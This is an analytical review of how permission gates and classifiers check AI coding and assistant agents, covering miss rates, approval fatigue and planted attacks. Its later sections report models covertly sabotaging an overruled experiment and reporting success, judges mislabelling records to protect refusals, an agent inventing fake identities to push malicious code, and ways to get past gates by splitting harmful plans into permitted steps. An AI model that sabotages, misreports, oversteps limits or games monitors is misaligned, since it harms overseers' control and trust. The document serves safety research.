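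Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. With the combination that Anthropic chose, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search or invented it.

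The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or disabling logs. Under these instructions, the classifier must assess what a command would do, including the contents of any script the agent has just written. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, but companies can add their own servers and services.

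The check decides in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to lean towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which considers the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026.

| | False blocks on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
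|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because a tool that wrongly blocks one call in twelve would be tiresome to use.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted something resembling approval without checking whether it covered the action. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could mean overwriting the repository's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that gained more than it lost.

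All of these figures come from Anthropic, and the 17% is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. Collecting more data the same way wouldn't fix this. If a classifier tends to overlook the same things people do, its true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

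The chance of a false block also grows with the number of checked calls in a session. At 0.4% per call, a session with 25 checked calls has about a 10% chance of at least one. Anthropic's later announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial, and treats this as evidence of useful work. False blocks alone could produce a figure of that size, so it is weak evidence without a count of how many denials were right.

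### People who approve almost everything

The usual alternative to a judge is a person, whose attention fades as requests pile up, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had told the software to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so a request to run a setup script would look routine even if the script damaged them.

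A high approval rate can't show that users want the agent to have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to habit, fatigue and pressure to keep working. One interviewee had refused several requests, then found the agent continuing by another route and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for a single action. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to judge than a line of shell code.

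In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people and its classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

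| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands in the right-hand column, so asking a tired user to review every action the classifier allows would have added very little.

The comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's advantage. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. The study also measured only catches, so a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is very large, and the testers' performance fell over a session, as would be expected with approval fatigue.

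*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked only 60% of the overreach.

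For a second group, a model decided which actions needed approval. It sent all 7 cases of overreach to the participants, but they approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the task. This group blocked only 40% of the overreach.

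Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that call, the first group approved about a third of the overreach and the second about 40%. Participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, whereas the testers had one dangerous command in a whole session, and because each request described its action in plain language. The study was small and simulated, but it was independent of any developer. It suggests that a judge that passes doubtful cases to a person can be only as good as that person's answer.

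### Real sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

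This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons to use real consequences, but users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages are also shares of *flagged* sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for minor reasons, the share with serious harm will be lower even if auto mode prevents no harm. The difference is consistent with the study of testers, but it is weak evidence on its own.

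Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran a harder test. Over two weeks, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, along with recommendations, and withheld another. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, including whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

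Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, so the set that Apollo held back is the fairer test. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Changes of that size would reduce a 12% miss rate to about 8%, so most of the gain seems real. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-block rate for the new version, so the extra information may have improved the tradeoff between misses and false blocks, or the classifier may just have become stricter.

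Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project without giving miss rates and focuses on problems that remained unsolved. One is when a classifier should block a risky change. Blocking it when the agent writes it also stops a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves few chances to intervene. Another is how to get informed consent for a task that lasts days without constantly interrupting the user.

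A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested hostile instructions planted in web pages and tool outputs, also at Anthropic's request. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval system, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time the results appeared. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the models under test might have succeeded more often. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

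### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 without Anthropic's involvement and found a miss rate of 81%. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a computing cluster or restarting a faulty service. The user's aim was always clear, but many requests left the exact target vague. For example, "My stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" authorises action on only one job, but colleagues own jobs with almost the same name. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to act on.

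The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 affected something it had no permission to change. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). Some were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design, so the classifier's errors explain only part of the 81%. Among the actions it did evaluate, the classifier missed 64 of 91 violations (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 acceptable actions (32%).

The classifier blocked 30% of the violations and 32% of the acceptable actions, so over the whole test it did about as well as a gate that blocked three actions in ten at random. Performance varied between tasks. For cancelled jobs, auto mode as a whole stopped 15 of 32 violations and only 6 of 57 acceptable actions. Restarts of live services accounted for more than half of the false blocks, partly because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and each retry counted again.

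The gap between 17% and 70% comes mostly from the choice of cases. Somebody had thought Anthropic's 52 actions were dangerous, so many of them probably looked dangerous, and a classifier that reads commands can often recognise a forced overwrite or a mass deletion. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the command looked the same either way. The output of the agent's search showed whose job it was, but the classifier never receives that output. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, no choice of threshold can make up for that missing evidence.

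The results for higher stakes fit this explanation. When the request concerned live systems instead of test ones, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. The classifier blocked more actions overall without becoming much better at distinguishing those it should block from those it should allow.

The 81% figure shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday use, and Ji and colleagues don't present it as one. They used simulated tools, one model and one attempt per request. Another model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. The test still shows that a miss rate depends on both the judge and the workload, so a company whose agents mostly handle shared jobs with similar names can't rely on a figure from Anthropic's own engineers.

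### Judging what a command does

If missing information causes the misses, supplying it should reduce both misses and false blocks. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) with a system called Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace, with no network connection, and records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted. A judge then reads a short report of these effects alongside the user's request. If the judge approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the workspace and tells the agent why.

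The method addresses a weakness of any judge that reads only commands. The command "make clean" follows instructions in a file in the project folder. Those instructions delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool did hidden damage, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
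|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Judging actions by their predicted effects prevented the most harm, but the judge still treated most of the harmless twins as suspicious. Using observed effects removed nearly all of that suspicion. This is an example of a lower curve rather than a stricter threshold on the same curve.

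Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode's official software on 682 tasks from another benchmark, in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly does damage. They used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the results reflect Anthropic's design rather than its model. Damage occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, 10.0% when Caper replaced the classifier in the same software, and 19.7% with no approval. The run with no approval used different software, which may account for some of the difference.

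These results come from Caper's own designers, and each system attempted each task only once. The method also applies only to actions that software can undo, which excludes emails and bank transfers.

### Exact checks that help the agent finish

Some of the rules that developers leave to a model's judgement don't need it. For example, whether an airline's policy allows a booking to be cancelled depends on the booking's fare, dates and insurance, all of which are in the database. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote exact checks for rules like this and tested them on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles requests from an airline's customers. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed command, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

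The researchers placed four checks in front of the tools to block ineligible cancellations, improper baggage changes, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent had not yet read. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the agent completed 29.6% of its attempts without the checks and 42.0% with them. A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

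On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, success rose from 14% to 33%, although safety checks usually make agents less useful. Success barely changed on the other tasks. A forbidden cancellation ruins the task as soon as it happens, and without an error message the agent never learns of the mistake. The check prevents the change and returns a reason, so the agent can look for a permitted solution. The returned reason may account for part of the gain, and the researchers did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much.

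A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result comes from a single set of runs, and the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 percentage points. The model still tried to make forbidden changes, and the checks blocked at least one such change in 43 of its 250 attempts.

An exact check applies its rule the same way every time, but the rule itself can be wrong. The cancellation check made 161 blocks, all of them correct. The baggage check made 42, but 40 of them stopped changes that the correct solution required, because its rule didn't match the airline's policy. False-block rates are therefore worth measuring for exact checks as well as for judges. In a second test, on a shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes, extra checks made no clear difference, and success fell slightly from 62.5% to 57.8%. The researchers also used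 the same 50 tasks to write and test the airline checks, so the benefit might be smaller on new tasks.

In one airline task, a customer lied to get a cancellation. The agent handled the request correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The check read the booking from the database, so the customer's lie did not affect it.

### How far this goes for accidents

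If an agent would otherwise make 100 overeager mistakes and the judge misses 17%, about 17 get through, and the user is clearly better off than with no check. The study of testers suggests that the judge is also better than a tired person clicking through requests. It doesn't show whether the judge is better than an expert who reads each command carefully, and Anthropic still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

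How much a judge helps depends on the work. It can stop most dangerous commands that look dangerous, but it may do little better than chance when the danger depends on who owns a file or what a script contains, until it is given that information. A developer who wants to rely on a judge therefore has to measure it on violations from their own setting, and use exact checks wherever the deciding facts are already in a database.

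None of these samples came from an agent that was trying to get past the check. Anthropic's 52 actions came from an overeager agent, and a vendor planted the commands that the testers faced. Apollo's attacks were the most demanding because people designed them to expose the classifier's weaknesses, but they were inserted into sessions in which the agent was not trying to evade it.

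## What separates a deceptive agent from a mistaken one

A careless agent and a deceptive one can propose exactly the same forbidden call, so a single call can't show which kind of agent made it. The difference lies in what the agent is pursuing and how it picks its actions. An agent is strategically deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- **Rejected goal.** It pursues something that its overseers would reject if they knew about it.
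- **Picture of the overseers.** It has some representation of what they believe or what they check.
- **Concealment.** It chooses actions because they keep those beliefs false.

The overseers are the people who set the agent's task and rules: the user, the company that runs the agent, and the developer of the model. The word "because" excludes mistakes. An agent that misreads a log and reports success gives its overseers a false belief, but it didn't choose the report to mislead them. None of the conditions requires consciousness or malice, and the agent's understanding of its overseers can be as simple as an expectation that they will notice a cancelled job.

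| Kind of misconduct | Rejected goal | Picture of the overseers | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | Not needed | No |
| Overeagerness | No, only a step the user wouldn't approve | Not needed | No |
| Recklessness | No, but the agent accepts harm along the way | Not needed | No |
| Planted instructions | Yes, the attacker's | Only if the attacker supplies one | Only if the attacker asks for it |
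| Gaming a reward | Yes, a high score without the work | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a model's tendency to keep trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm. It differs from overeagerness mainly in how much harm the agent will risk.

Gaming a reward is the hardest behavior to separate from deception. An agent games a reward when it raises a measure of success without doing the work, for example by writing code that returns only the answers a test expects. Anthropic (2025) distinguished this from sabotage in a pilot risk report. In cyber tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, every model sometimes tried to cheat. A faked result misleads the developer, but the agent may be pursuing only the score, without considering that anyone will read the result. Gaming rewards can lead to other misbehavior, though. IBTimes UK's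 *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

### Models that hid what they had done

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models from six developers into simulated jobs and searched for serious failures. To tell a mistake from a knowing conflict, they considered what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behavior changed in similar runs. They treated the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drives a model's actions.

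The transcript of one simulation meets all three conditions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a research agent at an AI company, and the project lead had overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when questioned directly. In its reasoning, Gemini noted that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it.

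Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, although many of them interfered. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, overrode the team in 13 of its 20 runs but told them each time. It rejected the goal openly, and a team that knows about a change can reverse it.

These figures are not a reliable ranking of the models. The researchers developed the scenario by looking for failures in a few models, including Gemini, and a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%.

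Models acting as judges can also be deceptive. Lynch and colleagues gave models records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always "no". Claude Mythos Preview answered incorrectly in 86% of calls when the prompt said that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, but in only 17% when it said that a "yes" would do so. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The records were the same in both versions, so the judges were choosing labels partly for their consequences.

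Some of the wrong labels came from an ambiguous question, since a judge could read "complied" as "followed the developer's principles". Under a stricter definition, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 7%, but it declined to give a usable label in most calls. A judge that declines is objecting openly, which leaves its overseers correctly informed. Better evidence of deception comes from a version of the original question that explicitly allowed declining, where several Claude judges still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of calls. Models from other developers mislabelled far less, but the records all concerned values that Claude models tend to defend. If a judge used as a gate shares the agent's objection to a task, it may let the agent's sabotage through.

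In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that a published safety result was misleading. Leadership reviewed the concern and told it to stop. After the software blocked its attempts to contact outsiders, the model gave an employee the evidence, described ways to get it out, and helped her word a public question so that it looked routine. The model was pursuing a goal that leadership had rejected, and it knew which channels were closed to it. It is less clear that this was concealment, because the employee asked for the innocent wording and the model repeatedly warned her about the risk to her career.

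The case studies also include a model that deceived people on its user's behalf. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself, and altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. The model misled the company's investors and broke its developer's rules, but it did not deceive its user, who wanted the payment hidden. Lynch and colleagues class this as harmful compliance. GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. A gate that treats the user's request as permission is unlikely to stop this behavior.

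### Restrictions on real websites

The case studies were simulations, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude's actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact.

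These four kinds of conduct fit overeagerness or recklessness better than strategic deception, because none of them requires a goal beyond the assigned task or an attempt to mislead anyone at Anthropic. The workaround for the fetching tool is still relevant to gates, because the agent treated a limit on its actions as an obstacle to the task. An agent can do this without any idea of what its overseers believe.

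### Fake identities in a security test

The July 2026 incident at UK AISI is harder to classify. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs.

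In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

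It is unclear whether the agent met the rejected-goal condition. It was trying to solve the challenge it had been given, and UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of that effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it had the instructions it needed and still went outside the permitted limits. Its overseers would have rejected its methods, but nothing suggests that it had any goal beyond solving the challenge.

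The other two conditions hold for the maintainer, but nobody has shown that they hold for UK AISI's staff. The maintainer was not one of the agent's overseers but had the same gatekeeping role, since the code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval. The agent supplied false evidence to get that approval. An agent can therefore use deception to get past a check without having a hostile goal, simply because it must pass the check to complete its task.

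The incident doesn't show how well a gate would have worked, because no purpose-built check was monitoring the agent's actions. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that missing monitoring is the common failure in this and similar incidents.

### Did the agent think its target was real?

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access. During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They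 then either let the agent continue or asked it about the situation.

An agent that attacks because of a mistaken belief should stop once somebody corrects the belief. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. An honest mistake therefore explains little of this behavior. The explicit prohibition had much more effect than the facts about harm, which fits recklessness.

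Mythos 5 also kept finding bad reasons to believe that the maintainer was simulated. When asked directly, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human developers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the agent continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete tasks. Their evidence for this cause is indirect because they couldn't see the details of the training.

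An agent's motivated reasoning can mislead overseers even if the agent isn't trying to mislead them. In a separate incident, one of Anthropic's tests accidentally reached the real internet. Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the misconduct, because the monitor was convinced by reasoning that the targets were simulated. A gate that never receives the agent's prose, like the classifier in Claude Code, is not exposed to that reasoning.

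Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, where success could tempt them to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
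| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Two models scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or outside its task, though it might reason differently outside a test.

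### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it behaves differently because it thinks somebody is testing it. Suppose that a model breaks a rule at a rate *d* when it doesn't suspect a test, never breaks it when it does, and suspects a test in a share *a* of the test runs. The test then measures a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *d*.

If *d* is 10% and *a* is 95%, the measured rate is 0.5%, one-twentieth of the rate expected in deployment if the model suspects nothing there.

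Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and the model never suspected a test, its true rate of delivering malicious code would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it suspected a test in 95% of the runs, only 15 would be informative, and the upper bound would rise to 18%.

The 95% is only an illustration, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that models' awareness of being tested had risen a lot. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the later models attacked less because they were safer or because they were better at recognising tests. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push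 Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic had found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation, which supports the first explanation, though both could be true.

There is also direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can suppress misconduct. In an experiment cited by Lynch and colleagues, researchers weakened the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to recognise a test, and its rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Removing transcripts in which a model mentions a test does not fully remove this effect, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

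Tests can also overstate misbehavior, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse than it would in deployment. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. But evaluators shouldn't dismiss such results, because in the incident Mythos 5 called real people simulated while it was targeting them.

Evaluation awareness affects which violations a developer can collect to calibrate a judge. Tests would mainly supply violations by models that did not recognise they were being tested. A model that waits until it believes nobody is testing it would contribute few examples or none, and its later violations would not be exchangeable with those the developer had collected.

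### Why a record of catching accidents gives no bound

The case against relying on runtime checks has four premises:

1. A gate decides on each action when the agent proposes it.
2. Some harms appear only in a sequence or set of actions, none of which looks forbidden by itself.
3. A strategically deceptive agent looks for such sequences, and for single violations that the gate is likely to miss.
4. A miss rate measured on accidents is an average over accidents, so it sets no upper limit for violations that an agent selects.

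If all four are true, a good record against careless agents guarantees nothing against a deceptive one.

Premise 1 is true of every gate, but by itself it is a limited problem because a gate can take earlier actions into account. The daily cap keeps running totals, and Claude Code's classifier receives the agent's earlier calls.

The whistleblowing case supports premise 2. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to score the model's coaching of the employee, because it consisted of individually reasonable disclosures and emotional appeals. They could count only the cruder cases in which a model sent the confidential material out itself. A gate could block those cases, but to stop the coaching it would need a rule about what the messages together were meant to achieve.

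Premise 3 mostly follows from the definition. An agent that chooses actions to keep its overseers' beliefs false will prefer actions that the overseers, and any gate they rely on, will accept. But the agent may be bad at deception, and a gate may well stop it. To succeed, it has to guess correctly what the gate will miss, and the maintainer in the UK AISI incident saw through a sustained attempt.

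Premise 4 is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that violations come in several kinds, that a share *p*ᵢ of accidents belongs to kind *i*, and that the judge misses that kind at a rate *m*ᵢ. The measured miss rate is

*p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*m*ₙ.

A mistaken agent doesn't choose the shares in this sum, but a deceptive agent can, and it can put all the weight on the kind with the highest *m*ᵢ. For example, suppose 95% of accidents are of a kind that the judge misses 1% of the time, and 5% are of a kind that it misses 90% of the time. The measured miss rate is about 5.5%, but an agent that uses only the rarer kind gets through 90% of the time. The 5.5% is correct for accidents, and a larger sample of them would only make it more precise.

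This last premise doesn't apply to exact rules such as the daily cap, which hold whatever the agent proposes. The argument against exact rules has to rest on premise 2, which concerns harms that the developer didn't write into any rule.

### The objection that current agents are careless

Someone who relies on gates could reply that deceptive agents hardly exist. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. In the summer simulation of a research agent whose objection had been overruled, ten of the twelve models hid nothing. If misconduct today comes from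 haste and bad judgement, then a gate tuned to accidents addresses the right problem, and its measured miss rate is the relevant figure.

This seems right as a description of most current misconduct, and it is a good reason to install a gate and calibrate it first on the errors that occur now. It is a weaker argument for a guarantee, which has to cover future agents as well as those researchers have already examined. A developer may replace the model behind a gate several times a year, and the new model can differ in both aims and ability. The absence of scheming in tests is also less reassuring when models increasingly recognise the tests.

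A careless agent can also deceive. Mythos 5 had an assigned task and apparently no hidden agenda, yet it invented people to get its code past a reviewer. A developer can use a 17% miss rate on overeager actions to estimate how often similar actions will get through. To promise anything about an agent that chooses its violations, the developer needs either rules that hold for every sequence of proposals or a miss rate measured against an opponent at least as good as that agent at finding the gate's weaknesses.

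## Harmful plans made of permitted steps

Even a rule that holds for every sequence of proposals forbids only what the developer wrote into it. An agent may therefore be able to reach a forbidden result through individually permitted steps. Researchers call this decomposition. A careless agent can do it without noticing, for example by overspending in small amounts, but a deceptive agent has a reason to look for such routes.

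To stop decomposition, a gate needs different things depending on how the steps cause harm. Sometimes the harm adds up, as when many small payments empty an account or many small exports copy a whole customer database. Sometimes it comes from the order of the steps. Reading a restricted file and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that reads the file and then sends an email may be leaking the file's contents. Sometimes it comes from the combined meaning of the results. Suppose the email-and-payments assistant writes to a contractor three times about an unnamed customer, mentioning her job in one email, her town in another and the date of her operation in a third. Together the emails might identify her, even though no single one does.

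### Harm that adds up

Suppose a gate blocks every transfer above $1,000, and the agent proposes forty transfers of $900. All forty pass, and $36,000 leaves the account. If the gate also caps the running total at $10,000, it allows the first eleven transfers, which total $9,900, and blocks the twelfth because it would bring the total to $10,800.

The first gate failed because it kept no record of earlier transfers. The fortieth transfer looks exactly like the first, so even a better judge, if it received only the current request, would have to either block an ordinary $900 payment or allow all forty. Storing a single number between requests is enough to fix this.

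*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) demonstrates the problem using Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine that evaluates each request separately in its standard configuration. The engine allowed ten identical transfer requests in a row from one agent. A developer can make it take earlier requests into account, but only by keeping counters in an outside database and checking and updating them in a single step.

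Agents also run up such totals by accident. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents of agents exceeding their budgets. In one of its tests, an agent kept retrying a multi-step task. It exceeded its spending cap in all 30 runs with each of five existing tools. It never did so with a system that tracked the remaining budget. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

AWS's problem with simultaneous transfers also arises when several agents share a counter. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team with a limit of 10 credits a day. The team has spent 9 when two agents, using different accounts, each spend one more at the same moment, bringing the total to 11. A database that only checks whether two programs are changing the same account would not detect a conflict.

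Waiting for human approval can cause the same error over a longer period. A person may approve a transfer that fit the budget when it was requested, but other agents may use up the budget before the approval arrives. Peng therefore requires each action to comply with the policy under the conditions immediately before it takes effect. A gate can meet this requirement by reserving the requested amount during the wait or by checking again once the approval arrives.

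Each running total stops only one way of splitting a sum. A cap for each recipient doesn't stop an agent from spreading the sum over many recipients, but a cap on the total across all of them would. A daily cap of $10,000 only slows down the agent with forty transfers, which can make eleven a day and finish on the fourth day. A monthly cap would stop it. All of these are exact rules, and Ray's theory covers rules that combine several totals, as long as the developer declares a finite list of them in advance.

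*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company as a whole accepted at most $250,000 a day of exposure, meaning money it could not get back. A price alert then made it sensible for every agent to buy at once. Each purchase was within the agent's own limits and no agent needed to deceive anyone, but the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, exposure reached 48 times the limit.

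Mohammadi's alternative is a shared ledger that charges each purchase to a budget before the purchase goes through. The charge is the loss likely to remain after refunds and cancellations. In the simulation, the charge was 52% of the price, and the real loss stays below that level 95% of the time. The ledger denies any purchase that would take the total charges over the budget.

No run with the ledger exceeded the company's tolerance. When a simulated attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into amounts below the individual limit, the individual checks allowed all of it, while the ledger allowed $459,000 however small the pieces were. That is close to the limit the rule implies, which is the $250,000 budget divided by 0.52, or about $481,000.

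The ledger allowed only 14% of the purchases that the price alert triggered, so a company using it would lose business whenever the rush was legitimate. An emergency stop that reacted to losses did not keep them within the limit, because it acted only after the money was gone. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when they were reported instantly and 2.2 times when reports were delayed.

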